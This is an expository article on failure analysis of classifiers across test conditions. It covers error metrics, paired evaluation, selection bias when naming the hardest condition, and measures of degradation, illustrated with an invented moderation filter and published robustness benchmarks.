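# Failure Analysis of Classifiers by Test Condition: The Hardest Condition, the Drop from Clean Performance, the Most Confident Errors and the Internal–External Gap

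## What is measured: items, conditions, scores and two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scans into tumour and no tumour. Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of items it gets right on a test set, a collection of items that were not used in training and whose correct classes have been recorded. That share describes performance on the test items as they are. In use, the classifier may also receive misspelled or reworded messages, blurred photographs, or patient records from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data. It can handle some of these changes well and fail badly under others, and an average score doesn't show which changes cause the failures.

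Failure analysis by test condition is a set of procedures for locating such failures. An analyst gives the classifier the same items in several forms, compares its errors across those forms, and then examines the worst mistakes individually. Researchers in medicine, image recognition and content moderation have each developed parts of the method, which is partly why its terms sometimes conflict.

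### Scores, thresholds and four possible outcomes

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a filter has to catch rule-breaking messages on a discussion site. Its test set contains 1,000 messages, of which 200 break the rules and 800 are harmless. The example and all its numbers are invented.

Violating messages form the positive class, though "positive" does not imply approval. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, trace the word to medical testing, where a positive result means the disease is present.

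The filter gives each message a score, in this case between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the message looks more like a violation. The score need not be a true probability, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80 percent of such messages break the rules. The site picks a threshold, here 0.5, and the filter flags every message that scores above it. Moving the threshold changes which messages the filter flags but not their scores.

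Each message then ends up in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. For the unaltered messages it looks like this:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Violating (200) | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless (800) | 40 false positives | 760 true negatives |

Statisticians call a false negative (a miss) a Type II error and a false positive (a false alarm) a Type I error, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the same names. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive items that the classifier misses, here 20 of 200, or 10 percent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative items that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5 percent. The two rates have separate denominators, so one can rise while the other falls. Many sources report the true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, which is 100 percent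 minus the FNR.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions, across both classes, that are right: 940 of 1,000, or 94 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the rules: 180 of 220, or about 82 percent. Precision therefore also depends on how common violations are in the test set, unlike the FNR and FPR, which are each computed within one class.

Which error matters more depends on what the classifier is used for. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the European Union's AI Act treats robustness, contrasts a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector. For the filter, it is better to exclude some acceptable videos than to let a harmful one through. A shop may accept false alerts if the detector catches most thieves.

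All of these figures are for a single threshold. To cover every threshold, an analyst lowers the cut-off from the highest score to the lowest and records the true-positive rate and the FPR at each step. Plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the filter flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The area under this curve, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

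The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves this with a short integral, and the same reasoning applies to the message filter. Each time the threshold drops past a harmless message, the curve moves 1/800 to the right, and its height there is the share of violating messages that score higher than that harmless one. The areas of the 800 strips add up to the average of these shares, which is the fraction of all 160,000 violating–harmless pairs that the filter ranks correctly (ties usually count as half).

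The AUC therefore measures separability, or how well the scores separate positive items from negative ones, regardless of the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defends it for this purpose and notes that rank-based measures ignore any change that keeps the order of the scores. If a fault halved every score the filter produced, the AUC would not change, but no message would score above 0.5 and the filter would catch nothing. Howard and colleagues add that two classifiers with equal AUC can differ at the threshold somebody needs, such as a threshold that produces almost no false alarms.

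### The item-by-condition table

A condition is one way of presenting the test items. The message filter has four: clean, meaning unaltered; with typos; paraphrased; and truncated, meaning cut off after a fixed length. Everything in the analysis rests on a table with one row per item and one column per condition. Each cell holds a score, and a further column holds the true label. Four of the thousand rows might read:

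| Message | True label | Clean | Typos | Paraphrased | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | violating | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| B | violating | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| C | harmless | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| D | harmless | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Applying the threshold to the scores in a column gives that condition's confusion matrix. Each row shows how the filter handles one message across conditions. The filter catches message B in its clean form but misses it once it contains typos, while message D stops being a false alarm. The cells hold scores because a tick or a cross would hide smaller changes. For example, the filter still catches message A with typos, but the score has dropped by 0.22, and a version with slightly more typos might get through.

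Most evaluations produce this information and then discard it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every published average should come with item content, test conditions, responses and per-item scores, because nobody can find a faulty item or an unintended shortcut from the average alone. The paper's accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Its format stores the original item separately from the adapted input the model received, just as rows are separated from columns here.

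An evaluation can have many columns. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 image classifiers on 10,000 photographs under nine kinds of digital corruption, each at two strengths, which makes 18 columns for altered images. They also used a smaller set of images rephotographed from a screen under 54 camera and lighting settings and from paper under 162.

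Using a single label for the whole row assumes that no alteration changes the right answer. A few typos rarely turn a threat into a harmless remark, but truncation can remove the sentence that broke the rules. The filter may then be right to allow the remaining text, even though the result is scored as a miss.

The other assumption is that rows are independent. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, where the sample size for any claim about new people is 30. The same problem arises with text. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a moderation filter built for Singapore, describes a noisy test set made by copying each text five times and randomly changing case, punctuation and spelling. The five copies of a message are repeated readings of the same item, so they should share a row.

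That experiment is also a real counterpart to the invented one. Its scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. On Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, the new filter's score fell from 87.1 on the original texts to 85.6 on the noisy ones, and that of OpenAI's moderation filter fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The score of the new filter's predecessor rose from 58.4 to 64.2. Because F1 combines misses and false alarms, these scores don't show which of the two changed.

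For the invented filter both are known. At threshold 0.5 the four columns give these results:

| Condition | Misses (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Accuracy | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 40 | 94.0% | 10% | 5% |
| Typos | 50 | 32 | 91.8% | 25% | 4% |
| Paraphrased | 36 | 72 | 89.2% | 18% | 9% |
| Truncated | 80 | 16 | 90.4% | 40% | 2% |

### Why the same items belong in every condition

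If an analyst instead collected 1,000 clean messages and a different 1,000 with typos, any difference between the two results would reflect both the typos and chance, since one batch may contain harder messages. A paired design avoids this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as running the things to be compared on the same units so that their outcomes can be compared item by item.

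The gain in precision follows from a standard formula. Let x be 1 when the classifier is right on the clean version of an item and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the altered version. With n items, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(x) + Var(y) − 2·Cov(x, y)) / n.

The covariance term is zero for two separate batches but usually positive when both conditions use the same items, because a message that is hard in its clean form tends to be hard with typos too. Subtracting this term makes the comparison less noisy. The argument is best known from comparisons of two language models on the same questions, where *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in noise "free" and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule. The same algebra applies to one classifier in two conditions.

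How much pairing helps depends on the condition. Wei and colleagues found that it reduced the standard error of an accuracy change, the usual measure of its sampling noise, by about 40 percent under digital corruptions but by less than 10 percent on the most extreme recaptures. The classifiers got so few of those recaptured images right that their results on them hardly varied, which left little variation for the clean results to predict.

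Pairing improves precision, but the stronger reason for it is that only paired records show which items changed. Wei and colleagues sort each pair of predictions into five outcomes: right both times; right then wrong (a harmful flip); wrong then right (a correction); wrong both times with the same answer; and wrong both times with different answers. A filter with only two classes cannot produce the last outcome. The fall in accuracy equals the rate of harmful flips minus the rate of corrections, so large numbers of each can cancel out.

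The filter's misses rise from 20 in the clean column to 50 with typos. The typos created 30 new misses if all 20 original misses persist, and 50 if the filter catches all 20 in their misspelled form. The totals are consistent with any number from 30 to 50, so finding the actual number requires comparing the results row by row.

Some published robustness measures discard this information. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested moderation classifiers on texts in which one sentence had been translated into German and back or paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It measured robustness as the absolute difference between a classifier's average output on the original texts and on the altered ones. If paraphrasing made a classifier flag 30 new messages and release 30 others, that difference would be zero.

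### Natural changes, attacks and new sources

Typos, paraphrases and truncation are natural perturbations, which are changes that occur in ordinary use without anyone trying to fool the classifier. ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted photographs, is the best-known collection of this kind for images. Tests often use imitations of natural perturbations. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), a report by Brown, Curtis and Goodwin of MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes adding noise to an audio file from having a person repeat the phrase in a noisy room. Adding noise to the file is cheaper but can be hard to relate to real conditions, so the report recommends also testing the real phenomenon where possible.

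An adversarial perturbation is a change that a person or a search program picks because it makes the classifier fail. TextFooler, for example, swaps words for near-synonyms until the prediction changes. Testing with random typos estimates the classifier's average performance on careless spelling, whereas an adversarial search looks for the worst case. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both, even where an attack is unlikely, because the search may expose weaknesses that random changes miss. The search usually runs against one model, so two classifiers tested this way may face different altered texts.

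A change of data source is different because the items themselves are new, such as messages from another site or scans from another hospital. Writers disagree on how to distinguish this kind of change from others. Brown and colleagues distinguish small perturbations of individual items from shifts in the whole distribution of the data. Tamponi and colleagues report that the literature commonly uses "natural robustness" and "distribution shift" for the same thing. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a study of how to choose test inputs, counts both corrupted and adversarial inputs as distribution shift, the first natural and the second malicious.

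In the item-by-condition table, a perturbation can be distinguished from a new source by whether the rows stay the same. A perturbation, natural or adversarial, adds a column to the existing rows, so results can be compared item by item. A new source adds new rows with their own labels. These new items have no clean versions for comparison, and the mix of topics, the writers and the labelling habits may all have changed at once.

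### What comes out of the analysis

The hardest condition is the tested condition with the worst value of a stated metric. The answer has to include the metric, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as specifying the "robustness of what" as well as the "robustness to what". Degradation is the loss of performance in a condition relative to the clean one. The error lists contain the most confident errors, which are the misclassified items whose scores lie furthest on the wrong side of the threshold, such as a harmless message with a score of 0.97 or a violating one with a score of 0.02. The remaining output, the internal–external gap, can mean either of two unrelated quantities.

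In medicine and most of applied machine learning, "internal" and "external" describe data. Internal test data are held-out items from the same source as the training data, and external test data come from a different source. The difference in source can be small or large. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, distinguishes temporal validation, on later patients from the same centres, from geographical validation, on patients from other centres or regions. The data gap is the same classifier's performance on internal test data minus its performance on external test data.

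In research on language models, "internal" and "external" describe where in the model a signal comes from. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these activations whether an answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls what such a probe recovers internal knowledge, and what the model's own output probabilities reveal external knowledge. It measures both as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher, a measure closely related to the AUC. Because "external" may wrongly suggest something outside the model, a footnote offers "observable" as an alternative. The readout gap is the probe's performance minus that of the model's own output on the same questions.

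## Finding the hardest condition, and checking that it is not noise

An analyst with an item-by-condition table can find the hardest condition by choosing the conditions and their severities, fixing a metric, computing it for every condition, and taking the worst value. The choice of conditions, severities and metric largely determines the answer. Taking the worst value also creates a statistical problem, because the worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it is.

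### Choosing conditions and severities

The first conditions to test are changes that the classifier will meet in use. For the message filter these are typos, paraphrase and truncation. Each can be mild or strong; typos, for example, might affect one letter in fifty or one in five. Analysts call this strength the severity, and they often test several levels to see where performance starts to fall. They should settle the list of conditions before looking at any results, because anyone who keeps adding conditions until one looks bad will eventually find one, whatever the classifier is like.

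Many alterations are also partly random, so a program that adds typos would pick different letters on a second run. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted inputs for models that handle several kinds of media, therefore averages accuracy over several random variants of each corruption and also reports accuracy on the worst one. If accuracy on the worst variant is far below the average, that one variant may account for much of the apparent weakness.

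### The answer depends on the metric

For the invented filter, five common metrics give these answers:

| Metric | Hardest condition | Next hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Paraphrased, 89.2% | Truncated, 90.4% |
| FNR | Truncated, 40% | Typos, 25% |
| FPR | Paraphrased, 9% | Typos, 4% |
| Balanced accuracy | Truncated, 79.0% | Typos, 85.5% |
| F1 | Truncated, 71.4 | Paraphrased, 75.2 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of violating messages that the filter gets right and the share of harmless messages that it gets right. Paraphrase is the hardest condition by plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is 86.5 percent, well above that of truncation. The two measures disagree because paraphrase causes mostly false alarms and four fifths of the test messages are harmless, so plain accuracy gives the FPR four times the weight of the FNR. If the error rates stayed the same but violations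 made up more than about 24 percent of messages, truncation would be the hardest condition by accuracy too.

One way to decide which condition is worse is to weight the two kinds of error. Suppose the site considers a miss as bad as c false alarms. The weighted total is then 36c + 72 for paraphrase and 80c + 16 for truncation, so truncation is worse whenever c is above about 1.3. Most operators will know whether their c is above or below 1.3, even if they couldn't give an exact figure. AUC, which ignores the threshold, might give yet another answer.

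### A search over 133 settings

Real searches can be much larger. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, so each acted as a classifier whose classes were the answer options.

The questions came from two existing tests, MMBench, which depends heavily on what is visible in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions that a model can sometimes answer without the picture. The researchers used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a fifth of each test. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, including blur, noise, fog, rotation and watermarks, and left the text unchanged. Forty-two of the alterations had three severity levels and the other seven, such as turning the colours into a negative, were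 either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Each model also answered with clean pictures and with no picture.

Two of the paper's summary figures bear directly on the hardest condition. The worst-case drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy in the hardest setting, in percentage points. The severe-failure rate is the share of the 133 settings that cost the model more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The main results cover the nine models that answered directly, without special reasoning modes:

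| Model | MMBench: worst-case drop | MMBench: severe-failure rate | MMMU-Pro: worst-case drop | MMMU-Pro: severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.3 | 3.8% | 7.4 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.2 | 5.3% | 9.0 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.4 | 3.8% | 14.5 | 12.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 30.5 | 9.8% | 11.1 | 14.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.7 | 8.3% | 12.3 | 16.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.4 | 9.0% | 9.6 | 9.0% |
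| Molmo2-4B | 33.1 | 4.5% | 5.6 | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 33.9 | 4.5% | 5.6 | 5.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.1 | 8.3% | 9.9 | 27.1% |

The worst-case drop and the number of severe failures can rank models differently. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B has the largest worst-case drop but fails severely in only 6 of the 133 settings, while InternVL3.5-4B has a smaller worst-case drop but fails severely in 13. The hardest MMBench setting for every model was upsampling, a resizing operation, at its highest severity. An operator who controls how pictures are resized could rule out that setting, and might then prefer Molmo2-8B. Drops on MMMU-Pro are smaller partly because scores there depend less on the picture. Removing it lowered the nine models' scores by 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

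The paper's main finding is that visual severity predicts difficulty poorly. Averaged over the nine models, low-severity glass blur, which displaces neighbouring pixels, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while high-severity darkening lowered them by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues also checked whether the drop from each alteration grew from low to middle to high severity, and it did not in 30 percent of cases on MMBench and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro. An analyst who tested only the strongest version of each alteration would therefore miss some failures.

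The 56 percent figure should carry less weight than the 30 percent figure. Most low-severity settings on MMMU-Pro lower accuracy by one percentage point or less, and three drops that differ only by noise would be out of order five times in six. Saxena and colleagues rule out sampling variance because their alterations are deterministic once the random seed is fixed. A fixed seed guarantees the same result on the same questions, but a different set of questions could have given a different result.

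Some of the large drops may partly reflect labels that no longer fit the altered input, as with the truncated messages. Inverting the colours lowered the MMBench score by 10.1 points, but it also turns a red car cyan. Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, but it also swaps above and below.

### When a condition stops being new

Researchers often use corrupted images to estimate how well a classifier will handle kinds of damage absent from its training data. ImageNet-C worked for this when classifiers were trained on curated photographs with little blur or noise. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that it no longer works for models trained on images collected from across the web. They searched one such dataset, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with the same kinds of damage. A high ImageNet-C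 score may now show only that the model's training data included such damage.

Li and colleagues designed six replacements that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with geometric shapes, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each comes in five intensities, and the full set, LAION-C, has more than 130,000 images in 16 classes. To check that these images were new, they compared them with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The models' scores also varied widely on LAION-C, whereas they had levelled off on ImageNet-C.

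The spread is the weaker evidence because the researchers picked distortions that were hard for models and tuned the highest intensity until either people or a standard model performed at chance. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the distortions being unfamiliar and some from their hiding the object, although the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers.

Whether a test condition must be new to the classifier depends on what the analyst wants to claim. If users will send blurred photographs, the operator needs to know how the classifier performs on them, and earlier exposure to blur is welcome. If blur stands in for all unforeseen damage, the training data must not contain it, and someone must check this again for every new model.

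### Why the worst result looks worse than it is

All these figures contain noise, because another sample of test items would have given slightly different ones. Write the measured drop in condition k as

D_k = δ_k + ε_k,

where δ_k is the true drop, which an unlimited supply of similar items would show, and ε_k is noise that averages zero. Each measured drop is then right on average. The largest of them is too large on average, because a condition is more likely to come out worst when its noise happens to count against it. If every condition had the same true drop and the noise were independent and normally distributed, the largest measured drop would exceed the true one by about 0.85 standard errors with three conditions, 1.5 with ten and 2.6 with 133.

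This is selection bias of the maximum. Economists call it the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the oil most. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on rankings of language models, distinguishes this bias, which is the advantage noise gives to whichever entry lands in the chosen position, from an ordinary statistical comparison, which tests whether a difference specified in advance exceeds the noise. A standard significance test on the worst condition therefore doesn't correct for selection bias.

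The exaggeration also depends on what the analyst compares the reported drop with. Suppose blur truly lowers an image classifier's score by 5 points and glare lowers it by 4, but the measured drops are 4.8 and 5.5. The analyst names glare as the hardest condition and reports a drop of 5.5. That is 1.5 points above the true drop under glare, but only 0.5 above the true drop under blur, which is really the hardest condition. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the first error the selective winner's curse and the second the global one. The difference between them, 1.0 point here, always equals the regret, meaning the loss from picking the wrong option.

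In the filter's results, paraphrase and truncation differ by 12 errors in 1,000 messages, or 1.2 points of accuracy. The standard error of that difference is between 1.0 and 1.4 points, depending on how many errors the two conditions share, so a new sample could easily reverse their order. Truncation's lead by FNR is more certain, at 15 points over typos with a standard error of at most 5.6.

### How much of a 5.6-point drop could be noise?

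VLM-RobustBench publishes enough detail for a rough check. Molmo2-4B lost 5.6 points in its hardest setting on MMMU-Pro, the largest of 133 drops on the same questions. The right comparison is with the largest drop that would appear by chance if none of the alterations had any effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that 15 percent of the answers flip by chance between the clean run and an altered run, equally often in each direction. With 532 questions, the standard error of a single drop is √(0.15/532), or 1.68 points. If the 133 drops were independent, the largest would average 2.61 standard errors, or about 4.4 points. They are not independent, because each is measured against the same clean run. If the noise of that run is all they share, half of each drop's variance is common to every setting and does not affect which one is worst. The expected maximum then falls to about 3.1 points. Under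 these assumptions, noise alone would produce a largest drop more than half the size of the reported one.

The paper's flip counts are much lower than 15 percent. Averaged over all settings, 2.75 percent of Molmo2-4B's answers went from right to wrong, and the published ratio of 1.32 implies that about 2.1 percent went the other way. The total is 4.8 percent, including flips caused by the alterations rather than noise. With that rate, the same calculation gives a largest drop of 2.5 points for independent settings and 1.8 for settings that share the clean run, both well below the drop of 5.6 points.

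The published accuracies, however, don't fit 532 questions. Qwen3-VL-4B's clean score of 31.5 percent, for example, is impossible, since 167 right answers give 31.4 percent and 168 give 31.6. All nine clean scores fit 324 questions. If that is the true count, the noise estimates rise to about 3.2 and 2.3 points, but the drop still stands out from the noise.

So at least one alteration hurts this model, but we can't tell from the data which is the hardest. The next-worst setting lowered the score by 4.6 points and two others lowered it by 4.3, so the worst setting is separated from them by only a few questions. On MMBench, upsampling is clearly the hardest for the same model, with a drop 9 points larger than the next-worst setting's. For Qwen3-VL-4B, however, that gap is only half a point.

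### Correcting the estimate, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the hardest condition on one half of the items and measure its drop on the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so the estimate has no selection bias. But each step uses only half the items, so the choice is less reliable and the estimate has a larger standard error.

A job-training trial shows how much this can matter. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) re-examined JOBSTART, a programme for people who had left US high schools early. At one of its 13 sites, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government tried the same model at 12 new sites, where the measured effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations that imitated the original trial, the usual estimate for the best site was too high about 85 percent of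 the time, and the usual 95 percent interval contained the true effect only about 80 percent of the time. Selecting a site with one part of the data and estimating its effect with the rest removed the bias, but the true effects at the selected sites were on average more than 25 percent smaller than at sites selected with all the data.

When Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to the real trial, though, the result for the best site hardly changed, so selection bias alone could not explain the failed replication. The original finding can hold up under such a check, as it did for Molmo2-4B.

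Conditions are also much easier to retest than training programmes. VLM-RobustBench left 2,126 MMMU-Pro questions unused. Testing a model on the clean versions of these questions and in its five hardest settings would take less than a fifth as many answers as the original sweep and would halve the standard errors. Picking the worst of the five settings on the new questions would bring back a little of the bias, but far less than picking the worst of 133.

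If no fresh items are available, the analyst can use wider, simultaneous intervals. These have a 95 percent chance of all containing their true values at once, so the protection extends to the worst condition, whichever it turns out to be. In the simplest version, 133 conditions require a margin of 3.56 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. For Molmo2-4B's drop of 5.6 points, the 4.8 percent flip rate gives a margin of about 3.4 points, or somewhat more if the hardest setting flips more answers than average. With the assumed flip rate of 15 percent, the margin would be 6.0 points and the interval would include zero.

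*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) builds intervals for the winner from a bound of this kind and extends them to the top few and near-winners. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) also covers the case where the analyst reports every result above a cut-off, as with the severe-failure rate.

Other methods model the selection directly, and the analyst must decide what the 95 percent refers to. A conditional interval contains the true value in 95 percent of the repetitions in which the same condition comes out worst, while an unconditional interval does so in 95 percent of all repetitions, whichever condition comes out worst. The conditional guarantee is stronger, but it can make intervals much wider. When Andrews and colleagues estimated the benefit of moving to the most promising neighbourhoods in 50 US areas, the average width was 1.13 percentile points for ordinary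 intervals, 21.46 for conditional ones and 3.58 for a hybrid that gives up the conditional guarantee. They recommend the hybrid unless there is a specific need for the conditional kind.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, explain when a conditional guarantee is needed. A claim about a named drug that was picked because it won a trial requires one, while a claim about the winner, whichever drug it is, may not. By the same reasoning, the claim "truncation lowers this filter's score by at least ten points" requires a conditional guarantee, but tracking the worst-case drop from one version of the filter to the next may not need one. Their method provides the conditional guarantee with shorter intervals by adding randomness to the choice of condition. The condition with the worst result is still the most likely pick, but the analyst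 will sometimes pick one with a slightly better result. In their example, an older conditional method gave intervals almost six times as long.

Resampling can estimate how much the search exaggerates the hardest condition's drop. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, developed a version for patient groups that researchers find by searching trial data. Applied to a classifier, the analyst would draw items at random with replacement, repeat the whole search, and record how far the drop for the condition that now ranks hardest exceeds that same condition's drop in the original data. The average excess over many draws is the main part of the correction. The correction works only if the analyst selects and reports by the same metric, so one calculated for selection by balanced accuracy doesn't correct a reported FNR.

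None of these methods is best in every case. Cross-fitting repeats the split with the halves swapped and averages the results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, it had the least bias when the options were similar. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options were far apart, and the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. An analyst whose worst condition is many standard errors worse than the next can reasonably report the uncorrected figure.

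### Measures of spread and small groups

Some evaluations summarise how much performance varies across all conditions or groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries, including the gap between the best and worst group, are also too high on average. For the variance the excess has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ_k²,

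where σ_k is the standard error in group k. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias.

Confidence intervals need a larger subtraction because the bootstrap, the usual way to compute them, resamples the data, which adds more noise to the noise already there. In a simulation of 100 groups that all performed equally well, 95 percent bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, with or without the first correction. After Lum and colleagues also subtracted the noise from resampling, the intervals contained zero more than 99 percent of the time. On a dataset of US incomes, the same correction removed the statistical evidence that a classifier's true-positive rate varied by race and age.

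The formula is meant for groups made up of different people. When every condition uses the same items, noise shared across conditions cancels out, so the term to subtract is the average variance minus the average covariance. The correction adjusts only the overall spread, so a reported worst-case drop is still as exaggerated as before.

The problem is worst in small groups, which appear quickly when an analyst divides the items by topic or language as well as by condition. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such analyses, lets users set a minimum group size. A minimum removes the noisiest candidates, but also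 any evidence about how the classifier treats those six women.

Herlihy and colleagues keep the small groups and fit a regression to all the data. Each group's predicted performance is a sum of effects for its attributes and their combinations, and a penalty shrinks the effects that the data support only weakly. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore also draws on data from other women and other patients over 80. These estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for small groups. However, the method can bias the estimate for a small group with unusually bad results towards the results of similar groups. An analyst could pool the severities of one corruption in the same way, but the drop does not always grow with severity. In VLM-RobustBench, the average drop for glass blur shrank as the severity rose.

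### Tested conditions and possible ones

These corrections cover only the conditions in the table. The message filter has been tested on misspelled messages and on truncated ones, but not on messages that are both. *Modality Fault Lines* includes combined corruptions for this reason, and measures how much lower accuracy is under the combination than under the worst of its component corruptions alone.

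Adding random variants doesn't close the gap either. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared deliberate attacks on an image classifier with random changes of the same size. A picture counted as a failure if at least one random change fooled the classifier. With as many as 700,000 random tries, the failure rate stayed well below that of the attacks, except when the changes were large. The paper also found that many attacks succeed only in narrow directions that ordinary noise would hardly ever hit. Random typos may likewise miss the most damaging misspelling, though this matters less if nobody is trying to fool the filter.

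Attack programs may not find the true worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the worst case relative to a pool of attacks, using the most effective attack for each image. Adding an attack to the pool can lower the estimate of robustness but never raise it, and the remaining distance to the true minimum is unknown. Rankings also depend on how much an attack may change the image. When Scionis and colleagues varied this limit in a standard ranking of defended image classifiers, 17 classifiers moved by at least five places.

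## Measuring the drop from clean performance

Paraphrasing raised the message filter's errors from 60 to 108 messages per 1,000. That increase can look minor or serious depending on what the analyst divides it by, and part of it may be due to chance.

### Four measures of degradation

Let A₀ be accuracy in the clean condition, A_k accuracy in condition k, and B the accuracy of a trivial rule that ignores the input. For the filter B is 80 percent, because letting every message through is right for the 800 harmless ones. The four usual measures are:

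| Measure | Formula | Typos | Paraphrased | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A₀ − A_k | 2.2 points | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Relative drop | (A₀ − A_k) / A₀ | 2.3% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| Error ratio | (1 − A_k) / (1 − A₀) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of above-baseline performance lost | (A₀ − A_k) / (A₀ − B) | 16% | 34% | 26% |

For paraphrase, the absolute drop is 94.0 − 89.2 = 4.8 points, or 48 extra mistakes per 1,000 messages. The relative drop is 4.8/94.0 = 5.1 percent, which is close to the absolute drop because clean accuracy is close to 100 percent. The error ratio is 10.8/6.0 = 1.8, so mistakes nearly double. The last measure divides the drop by the filter's 14-point lead over the trivial rule. The result is 4.8/14 = 34 percent, so paraphrase removes about a third of that lead.

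For one classifier on one test set, A₀ and B are fixed and all four measures rise with the absolute drop, so the hardest condition is the same under all four. The measures can give different rankings when the analyst compares two classifiers, or one classifier on two test sets.

Some evaluations combine one of these measures with others in a single index. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) averages the relative drop with changes in calibration, answer variety and failure severity, and reports that other weightings gave very similar scores. A developer still needs the component scores to know what went wrong.

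### A smaller drop can belong to the worse classifier

Suppose an alteration raises one classifier's error from 10 to 20 percent and another's from 30 to 36 percent. The first degrades more by absolute drop in accuracy (10 points against 6), relative drop (11 percent against 9) and error ratio (2.0 against 1.2), although it is more accurate in both conditions. A fourth measure, the share of above-baseline accuracy lost, depends on the baseline. If a trivial rule gets 50 percent right, the first classifier loses 25 percent and the second loses 30 percent, which reverses the order.

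The system with the smallest drop can still be less accurate on damaged pictures than one with a larger drop. In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) tested six systems that answer questions about pictures, using 14 kinds of image damage at five severities. ViLT had the smallest relative drop, about 8 percent, and the best combined robustness score on the benchmark. LLaVA-13B lost about 9 percent, but it scored 72.5 percent on damaged pictures, higher than ViLT's 71.3 percent on clean ones.

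Anyone choosing between classifiers should therefore compare errors in the conditions they expect. The drop is more useful to a developer, since it shows how much performance the classifier might regain if it handled the alteration perfectly.

The drop also depends on a reliable clean score. A third system in the same benchmark, PNP, fell from 64.8 percent to between 41.8 and 46.0 percent under every kind of damage. Changing the brightness lowered the other five systems' scores by at most 2.6 points but lowered PNP's by 18.8. PNP may be unusually fragile, but a clean score from a different setup could also produce such a nearly uniform fall. A simple check is to run the altering program at zero strength and see whether it reproduces the clean score.

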